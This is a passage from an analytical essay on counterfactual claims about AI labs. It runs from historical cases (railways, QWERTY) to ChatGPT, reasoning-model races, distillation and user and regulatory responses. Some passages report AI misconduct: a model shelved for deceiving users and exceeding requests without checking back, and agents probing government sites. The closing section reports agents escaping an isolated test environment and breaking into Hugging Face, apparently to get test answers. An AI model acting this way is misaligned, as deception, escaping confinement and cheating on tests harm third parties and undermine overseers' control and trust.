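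Some of the errors may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models failed to account for the word "without". The question was what would have happened *without* the policy, so if a programme had raised school attendance, the correct answer was "decrease". A model that missed the "without" would answer "increase". When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". This kind of mistake would also explain why the models did so poorly on the intuitive cases, and why reasoning step by step helped so much there.

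Accuracy on the directional questions fell from 72% to 34.2% when the prompt mentioned unnamed analysts who thought the policy had made no difference. This matters for arguments about AI labs because claims that "it would have happened anyway" are common in debates about AI, and someone who mentions one while asking a model for its view may get it back as the answer. GPT-5.2, however, answered 94.3% of the directional questions correctly across all the prompts, so not all models have these weaknesses.

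Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine also tried the 40 cases, and each got between 63% and 65% right. But the models' training data probably included many of the published findings, whereas nobody has published an answer about what a rival lab would have done.

### America without railways

Economic historians have tried to answer such questions for a whole economy. In the early 1960s, many of them assumed that American growth had depended on the railways. Robert Fogel tested this assumption in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by estimating how much worse off the country would have been in 1890 without them.

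Fogel concentrated on farm products. He took the goods that farmers actually shipped in 1890 and calculated

social saving = cost of moving them without railways − cost of moving them with railways.

For long journeys, such as from Chicago to the East Coast, the main alternative to rail was water. Boats were cheaper, and using them would have cut freight charges by about $38 million. But water transport had other costs. Cargo got damaged, workers had to load it more than once, and wagons had to carry it to and from the water. Because boats were slow and canals froze in winter, merchants would have needed bigger stocks, at a cost Fogel put at $48 million. Taxpayers had also paid for some of the waterways. Overall, Fogel estimated that the railways saved $73 million, or about 0.6% of the country's gross national product.

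Short journeys mattered more, because farmers far from water would have had to use wagons, which were expensive. Including these journeys brought the total to about 2.7%. Without railways, Americans would presumably have dug more canals, and Fogel identified about 5,000 miles of them that engineers could have built. Allowing for these canals and for better roads reduced the loss to about 1.8%. If the economy was growing by 4% a year, even a 2.7% loss would have put it only about eight months behind.

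Fogel's calculation compares trains with boats and also considers what people would have built without railroads. But it assumes that farmers would have sent the same goods from the same places, when they would actually have moved or grown something else. Fogel thought that this assumption made his estimate of the loss too high. The estimate also leaves out manufacturing, where the effect might have been larger.

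Later economists revisited the question with better data. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth: A "Market Access" Approach*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) estimated that removing the railways would have cut the value of farmland by 60%. This loss equals a little over 3% of national output a year, which is broadly consistent with Fogel's result. Unlike Fogel, they found that new canals and better roads could have made up for little of the loss. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), who studied manufacturing in *Growth Off the Rails*, found that the productivity of the whole economy would have been roughly a quarter lower without railways. After sixty years of work, Fogel's estimate for farm goods holds up reasonably well, but there is a lot of doubt about the conclusion people drew from it.

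The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different kind of objection in *Logic and Society* (1978). Fogel had suggested that without railways, inventors might have developed motor vehicles sooner. Elster argued that to support this, Fogel would need a theory of what makes people invent things. But a theory good enough to show that the car would have come earlier might also show that somebody was bound to invent the railway in nineteenth-century conditions, which would rule out the world Fogel wanted to describe. The better a theory is at predicting what follows from the antecedent, the more likely it is to imply that the antecedent couldn't have happened.

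Elster's objection weakens Fogel's claim about canals less than his claim about cars. Canals already existed in 1890, with known costs and published freight rates, so Fogel needed no theory of invention to add more of them. The objection is serious for a claim such as "if nobody had built large language models, researchers would have built safer, specialized systems instead". Explaining why researchers would have turned to specialized systems requires an account of what draws money and talent to one kind of AI, and that account may imply that somebody would have built the language models. A claim about one lab's choice is less vulnerable, because a theory of the industry can imply that someone would build a chatbot without implying that any particular company would.

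### The keyboard

Economists have argued for decades about whether people type on an inferior keyboard. The economic historian Paul David told the story in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY layout came out of efforts in the 1870s to stop the typebars of early machines from jamming. Typists learned it, so employers bought machines that had it, so more typists learned it. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, switching was too costly for any one typist or employer. According to US Navy experiments that David cited, retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

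David's story contains a design claim, that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better, and a claim about responses, that people's reactions to one another kept it from being widely adopted. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both claims in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990).

Liebowitz and Margolis found that the Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard layout and compared them with 18 who got more training on QWERTY. The Navy measured the two groups' progress differently, in ways that favoured the Dvorak layout, and Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the Second World War. A 1956 experiment for the US government's General Services Administration had better controls. Ten typists switched to the Dvorak layout and needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved less with practice than ten QWERTY typists did.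 Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that the Dvorak layout's advantage was small, if there was one.

On adoption, they argued that QWERTY had faced much more competition than David's story suggests. Many companies sold typewriters with other layouts and entered typists in public speed contests, where a much faster layout could have shown its advantage. Large employers could also have retrained their own staff and kept the benefit. If retraining typists on Dvorak's layout had paid for itself in ten days, it is hard to see why so few employers did it.

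Liebowitz and Margolis argue most convincingly against the claim that a much better keyboard lost to QWERTY. They don't show that QWERTY is the best possible layout, and David's broader point, that early accidents can decide which standard everybody uses, could be true even if the standards are about equally good. But the policy lesson people drew from his article, that markets can leave everyone stuck with the worse technology, depends on that technology being noticeably worse.

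Dvorak's layout also didn't exist when QWERTY spread, so nobody in the 1880s could have chosen it. A claim about what early manufacturers should have done has to compare QWERTY with the layouts available then. People make a similar mistake about AI if they say a lab should have built in 2022 what researchers only worked out how to build in 2026.

### Six tests for a historical counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments. The table applies them to a claim about the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022: "If OpenAI had waited another year to release ChatGPT, other labs would have tested their first chatbots for longer."

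| Criterion | What it requires | The ChatGPT claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows from it. | Does OpenAI also stop selling its models to software developers? "Tested for longer" needs a measure, such as the weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. |
| Logical consistency | The principles linking the "if" to the "then" must fit with each other and with the "if". | If competition makes labs hurry, why didn't it make OpenAI hurry? |
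| Historical consistency | Change as few well-established facts as possible. | Only one company's decision has to change. |
| Theoretical consistency | The principles should agree with well-supported theories. | Models of AI races allow rivals either to slow down or to speed up. |
| Statistical consistency | The principles should agree with what usually happens. | Few product launches are similar enough to show what usually follows a delay. |
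| Projectability | The principles should predict other things that we can check. | If a surprise launch makes rivals hurry, their testing should also have got shorter after other surprise launches. |

The claim does fairly well on historical consistency, because changing one release date is the kind of small departure that the closest-worlds theory also favours. A critic can address logical consistency by giving OpenAI a reason to wait unrelated to competition, such as a legal dispute, but should then check that the reason wouldn't have affected other labs. For example, a lawsuit over training data might have delayed everyone.

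Theory and statistics do not settle the direction of the effect. The opposite claim, that other labs would have tested *less* because each saw a chance to be first, meets these criteria equally well. Meeting them makes a counterfactual worth discussing but does not show that it is true.

Projectability best separates the two claims because it leads people to look for evidence outside the disputed case. Someone who thinks launches make competitors hurry can collect other launches, note which ones surprised competitors, and compare how long those competitors tested their next models. If testing didn't get shorter, that would count against the principle and the claim about ChatGPT that depends on it. However, this comparison requires labs to disclose when they finished each model, and they often don't.

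### When a claim can be tested

The daycare study is a good example of a counterfactual that researchers could test. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten daycare centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who came late, and four didn't. Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with fines and stayed about the same at the others. We can't observe what would have happened at those six centres without fines, but the other four give a good idea of it.

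One advantage the study had over many arguments about AI is that the change it examined was small. The centres introduced a fine but kept the same parents, staff and opening hours, so there was little else to account for. A claim that a lab might have released one model two months later is similar, because its rival's budget, plans and habits would probably have stayed much the same. But if the lab had never existed, its staff would have worked elsewhere and its investors would have put their money into something else, and each of these changes needs its own estimate.

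Counterfactual claims are easier to judge over short periods than long ones. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that an unpredictable event, such as a new competitor or a new law, changes how everyone behaves. The chance of at least one such event is about 14% over three months and 95% over five years. An analyst might therefore predict quite well what rivals would have done in the three months after a delay, but still have little idea whether the world would have been better off five years later.

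It also helps to know what people would have used instead. Fogel could look up what boats charged. If a lab had withdrawn a coding assistant, a researcher could list the other assistants on sale that month, with their prices and test results, and ask customers which they would have chosen. The researcher could not make such a list to check a claim that society would have relied on a kind of AI that nobody has built.

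Finally, there have to be comparable cases, like the four centres without fines. Labs sometimes create these by releasing a system to some countries or customers before others. A researcher can then compare how people behaved with and without it. This works better for studying users than rivals, because a competitor usually plans for the whole world at once, and there is no comparable competitor that was unaware of the release. The nearest substitute is to compare the same competitor's responses to several launches, but this is weaker because its position may have changed between them.

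## Whether competitors would have taken the same path anyway

Since 2022, frontier labs have released, copied and withheld enough systems to allow some comparisons of this kind. People who say that a lab's choice made no difference usually mean that a competitor would have done the same thing. A competitor might have done all of it immediately, only part of it, or all of it later.

### Full, partial and delayed replacement

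Suppose a lab decides not to release a system that would have caused h incidents a month. After d months, competitors release systems that together cause f × h incidents a month. Over T months, the lab's restraint prevents this many incidents:

h × T − f × h × (T − d)

In this invented example, h is 10.

| What competitors do | f | d | Prevented in 2 years | Prevented in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
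| Nothing | 0 | | 240 | 600 |
| Replace the system fully at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace 60% of it at once | 0.6 | 0 | 96 | 240 |
| Replace it fully after 6 months | 1 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Replace it after 6 months with something 20% more harmful | 1.2 | 6 | 24 | −48 |

If competitors replace the system fully and at once, the restraint prevents none of these incidents, so a path claim based on them fails. If they replace only part of it, the benefit keeps growing for as long as part of the gap remains. If the restraint only causes a delay, it prevents a fixed number of incidents, and any further benefit depends on how people use the time. In the last row, the restraint looks good for three years and bad after that.

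Competitors can also replace a system's benefits without replacing its harms, or the reverse, so f may need a separate estimate for each. Fletcher and Khan look for "leverage nodes" in the history of AI, decision points where a small change had large effects later. A lab's decision is unlikely to be a leverage node if a competitor would soon have done the same thing in full.

### ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, several rivals already had chatbots. Google had shown LaMDA in May 2021 and began letting small groups try a restricted version in August 2022. Two of LaMDA's creators had left Google to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Meta had put BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for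 safety research instead of releasing it.

ChatGPT set off a boom that none of these systems had, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT and ran on a version of LaMDA, a model Google had first shown 18 months before ChatGPT. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, says the race caught Google unprepared despite what should have been a head start of years. Before ChatGPT, Google had the technology but little evidence of how many people wanted it.

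Anthropic showed restraint by holding Claude back, and OpenAI filled the gap with ChatGPT within about eight months. This looks like delayed replacement, but ChatGPT's release date may not show when OpenAI would have acted if Anthropic had never existed. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Claude affected the race even though the public couldn't use it.

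Google's behavior suggests that, without OpenAI, competitors could have taken much longer to build giant models. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao reports that after GPT-3 came out in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until after ChatGPT. Hao also reports that Chinese companies and investors began spending heavily on giant models only after ChatGPT, and she concludes that even in Silicon Valley nobody but OpenAI had been willing to spend so much.

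"It would have happened anyway" could refer to the release of a good chatbot or to the amount of money companies put into AI in 2023. If OpenAI had waited another year, somebody else would probably have released a good chatbot. Companies are less likely to have invested as much, because that depended on a chatbot becoming as popular as ChatGPT.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Other companies soon released their own reasoning models.

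| Developer | Model | Release | Weeks after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 20, 2025 | 19 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 24 |

Most of the ingredients were public before o1. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1.

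DeepSeek's paper on R1 suggests that the remaining step was simple. An experimental version called R1-Zero started from an ordinary language model and received rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. It had no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. It is hard to believe that everyone else would have missed such a simple method for many years.

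But a method can look simple once someone has shown that it works. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so rivals couldn't copy it directly. It did publish graphs showing that o1 became more accurate with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. A research manager at another lab could use those graphs to argue for a large budget for similar work.

DeepSeek may have been close to a reasoning model before September 2024, or it may have done most of the work in the ten weeks after o1. The release dates fit both possibilities. If DeepSeek was already close, a reasoning model would have appeared nearly as soon without OpenAI. If it started because of o1, the whole sequence in the table might have begun much later without OpenAI. Reuters had also reported in July 2024 on an OpenAI reasoning project code-named Strawberry, so rivals may have started to respond before o1 came out.

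### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, so the counterfactual in this case is a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

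Customers who wanted a powerful model already had several to choose from. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison noted that Astra would cost the same as Fable 5.1 and was clearly meant to compete with the Fable models. Later that month xAI released Grok 4.7. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, about an hour before OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models. Willison (2026) called it a new price war.

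OpenAI therefore kept one improvement out of a crowded market by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The relevant measure is the model's marginal risk, meaning what it would have added to the risk from these other systems. That could still be large if the model deceived people more often than the other systems did.

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, six weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second overall on November 17. Customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for a better model. If the new models deceive people less than GPT-6.1 Astra would have, customers still got most of the usefulness they would have had from it, with less of the harm.

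Six weeks is very little time to develop a frontier model, so Anthropic must have been well advanced with Fable 5.2 when OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision might have changed Fable 5.2's launch date, but it probably isn't why Anthropic built the model. Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have hurried if OpenAI had released Astra in October.

Rivals have also shown signs of matching each other's restraint. Two and a half weeks before the shelving, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On November 30 Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hours later Altman called for limits on superintelligence, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman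 Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

The labs could have acted alike without influencing each other, though. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes pressure on all of them from lawmakers and technology experts after a series of incidents with AI agents. Siegler mentions less flattering explanations for the slower pace that summer, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before going public.

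### How fast others can follow

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to compare them with the best publicly available closed models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so the lag depends on the skill as well as the developer. Both comparisons leave out leading labs' unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

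These figures measure how long a follower takes after somebody has shown what is possible, not how long it would have taken alone. They therefore do not support the conclusion some people draw, that a lab can delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months. Suppose a company needs three months to reproduce a method it knows will work, but would need two years to find the method alone. The measured lag is three months, yet without the leader the company would have arrived 21 months later than it did. The lag would also be three months for a company that was already three months from finding the method by itself, even though the leader made no difference to when that company arrived.

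If the leader's success only ever helps the follower, then without it the follower would have needed at least as long as the measured lag, with no upper limit implied. Evidence of an upper limit has to come from what the follower was doing before the leader succeeded, such as Anthropic's work on Claude before ChatGPT.

Followers can also learn directly from a leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed US official, the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

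R1-Zero supports the second view to some extent, since it learned to reason without access to o1's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek has said that it didn't deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used contained some of them. One experiment from early 2025 can't show how much distillation contributed to the models of late 2026.

The dispute matters for claims about other paths because a lab that relies on distillation depends on the labs whose models it distills. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up, their short lag is poor evidence that Chinese labs would have reached the same point had every American lab stopped. If only one American lab had stopped, Chinese labs could have distilled another's models. Other labs also can't distill a model that is kept private, so they may take longer to match GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities than if it had been released.

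Companies don't always try to lead when they can follow. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. But both are large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two labs had closed or never existed, Microsoft and Amazon would have had a stronger reason to build frontier models themselves.

### Did safety-minded founders change the course of AI?

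People who worried about AI helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can also ask whether others would have taken the place of these labs. In the alternative history mentioned earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and none of the three labs exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies still discover that larger language models work better, but years later. By then chips are cheaper and businesses already rely on AI, so progress is sudden. Almost nobody is working on safety because no one has spent a decade arguing for it.

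This is the case in the last row of the section's opening table, where a replacement arrives late and does more harm. The post says its story is fiction and not evidence, but uses it to question the assumption that without these labs, the world would simply have had more time to make AI safe.

One reply is that the world would have looked much the same by 2025, perhaps six months to a year behind, with less attention to catastrophe. Thinking machines were already common in science fiction and philosophy classes, and many technically skilled people wanted to build them. On this view, Yudkowsky sped up AI development by introducing founders to funders, but others would have carried it on without him. A counter-reply is that technologies don't always advance as soon as they can. Solar power, for example, received little investment for a couple of decades.

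Other critics argue more specifically that Anthropic's founders acted as moderate accelerationists, people who speed AI up while trying to make it safer. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his cofounders worked on the same models. According to Hao, some colleagues preferred to enlarge the models gradually, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once.

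People who favoured building such models early expected another company to do so soon, and thought a leading lab could use its head start to make them safe. Some also argued that if AI developers waited while chips improved, someone could later use all the extra computing power at once, making progress dangerously abrupt. Critics answer that no other company was ready to spend so much, that OpenAI's publications showed competitors what to do, and that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more. They guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

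Published model sizes allow a rough check. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A year later, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around January 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did.

The estimated eight-month delay to GPT-3 is much closer to "six months to a year" than to "a few years". But the calculation starts from GPT-2, which the same people built, and assumes that companies would have kept paying for larger models as they became more expensive. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, from April 2022, shows that a rival was willing to train giant models before ChatGPT, but not that it would have done so without GPT-3. Model size was also only part of what made ChatGPT possible, so an eight-month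 delay to GPT-3 could have delayed the chatbot by more or less than eight months.

### The race to the top

Amodei's defence of Anthropic is a path claim. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that a carefully run company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Most of that reduction would have to come through the response term, because Anthropic's own precautions do little to make other companies' models safer.

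He calls the mechanism a race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they may also feel pressure to match its conduct. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

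Amodei is well placed to see this happen, but he also has an interest in believing it. A company that hears from a few departing candidates may also be hearing from its own staff and governments. The dates of the labs' safety frameworks are easier to check. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

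We would expect this order from a race to the top. But the British government was also asking labs for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Some would probably have done so without Anthropic, though their policies might have been less detailed because officials would have had no working example to show them.

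Restricted releases are similarly ambiguous evidence. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities, Semafor wrote that the move echoed Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. But OpenAI's framework already treated such abilities as critical. OpenAI had also withheld the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked at OpenAI then, so they may have influenced that decision.

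If recruiting drives the copying, companies that compete with Anthropic for staff should copy it more than others do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers' safety practices in 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind close behind, while the Chinese developers got a D or worse. These grades fit the prediction, but Meta and xAI, which recruit from the same pool as Anthropic, also got a D or worse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had founders who worried about AI from the start, which could explain their grades without any copying.

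Rivals copy Anthropic's products as well. Anthropic introduced Claude Code, an agent that writes software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released a comparable tool in April, and Google did so in June. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, the newsletter Latent Space (2026) welcomed it as an answer to Anthropic's progress and said it was now Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division's turn to respond. Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can do more to move others towards better practices, being ahead also accelerates the field. Competition can weaken safeguards too. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it relax some of its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them.

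To compare the world with one where Anthropic doesn't exist, a critic also has to say where its people would have gone. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or helped it build larger models sooner. There would also have been one fewer frontier lab, which usually reduces the risk in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But teams in that model can't learn safety methods from each other, so it leaves out the main benefit Amodei claims. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) also credits competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Someone who values those things would consider the loss of a competitor a drawback even if it made AI somewhat safer.

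## How users and regulators would have responded

A rival can fill the gap a careful lab leaves only if customers want the rival's product and regulators allow it, so users and regulators affect how much of a safer design's advantage remains. They also tend to leave better records than rival labs, because users complain in public and legislators publish their bills.

### What users can do to a design

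Users can switch to another product, adapt their current one for other purposes, or demand that the company restore something it removed. Any of these responses can help or hurt a safer design. For example, a bank might switch to a safer system because its auditors insist on a system they can check.

Claims about a design usually describe the system as the lab ships it, but users can adapt it after release. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a game developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that fed GPT-4's answers back to it so that it could work through a task by itself. This turned a system that answered questions into an agent, though not a reliable one. Users can change an open-weight model even more thoroughly. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. Most people outside China would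 call that an improvement, but similar retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

Users can strongly demand the return of a feature they have lost, as OpenAI found after it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed older models from ChatGPT's menu. One of these, GPT-4o, was warm and often flattering. OpenAI said that on questions designed to invite flattery, flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5, which made the new model safer in this respect. Many users hated the change, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day, Sam Altman said paying customers could keep GPT-4o and admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued it. By August 12, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying customers, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in flattery.

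The complaints clearly pushed OpenAI back towards the old design, but it is much harder to say how many customers would have left if OpenAI had ignored the complaints. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. But free users couldn't choose it by then, and OpenAI had spent six months adjusting its newer models, so more than 0.1% might have left in August 2025.

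In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that people mocked it publicly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, so a prediction based on those trials would have been wrong.

### Do people leave over refusals?

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask two anonymous models a question and choose the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Models that refused on ethical grounds won much less often than models that answered, and less often than models that said they weren't able to help. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, or when the model explained its refusal in detail. This is good evidence that refusals annoy people. But we can't infer from the penalty how many customers would leave,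 because choosing a winner takes little effort, while leaving a product can mean losing saved conversations and learning to use another one.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at switching between sites by comparing American states that made pornography sites check visitors' ages with states that didn't. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that didn't comply rose by 48%. The percentages have different bases, so they don't show what share of the first site's visitors moved to the second.

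Professionals may have better reasons to switch, since a cautious model could be the less safe choice for those responding to attacks. After AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, its staff reconstructed the attack with open-source models of their own, according to OpenAI. A security specialist quoted in ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* warned that companies will switch to models without safeguards if the safeguards hinder their response to attacks.

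There is less evidence that people stay with a company because it is careful. The best example may be from February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to the research company Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Some users evidently reward restraint. But they were reacting to a widely covered political dispute, and a safer training method rarely gets as much attention. The one-day figure also doesn't show how many of the users who uninstalled ChatGPT later came back.

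### Cheap models from China

Businesses often care more about price. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Another motive, according to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), is that some companies see the frontier labs as potential competitors and don't want to depend on them.

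These companies were not necessarily looking for a model with weaker safeguards. If a lab's precautions make its product slower or more expensive, some customers will leave, just as they would if it became slower or more expensive for any other reason. But a list of well-known adopters doesn't show how many would leave over a given slowdown or price increase. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know how much work each company had moved and what price would have kept that work with the original provider.

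Switching can also provoke regulators. The chairs called the trend a security risk, said that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Olson expects that many American businesses might revolt against restrictions on Chinese models. As companies come to rely more on a cheap model, officials have more reason to restrict it but find it harder to do so, an effect that analysts would miss if they treated users and regulators separately.

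### From voluntary frameworks to state laws

Legislators often require what some companies already do. By the middle of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks. California's SB 53 then made every large frontier developer publish one. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

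According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state lets companies design their own precautions and then checks what they say about them, because companies have much of the technical expertise. The law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The table draws on *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

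| Law | Signed | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
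| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

So the laws have spread and become somewhat stricter, a response that makes one lab's good practice more valuable. But the frameworks may also have weakened the first law, California's SB 53. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 requires neither, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. Because labs had already published frameworks, legislators knew they could require them, and companies could say they were already acting responsibly. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a tougher law or none.

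Some early supporters of the frameworks had expected governments to go much further and turn the labs' promises into binding rules, including rules that would make a lab delay a dangerous model. In early 2026, some of them said that this had become very unlikely and that the political will to slow AI down was much weaker than they had hoped. This is consistent with the spread of the state laws, which mostly require labs to disclose what they do and never require them to stop.

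Federal policy also changed after a lab's decision. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. By May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft order would have given the government 90 days to review them. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed version allowed 30, after objections from industry. Officials may have been responding to Anthropic's restraint or to the model's abilities. They might have acted sooner if Anthropic had released Mythos.

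### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards turned down. It meant to confine them to an isolated environment, but AI agents running on two of the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. An outside investigation later found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

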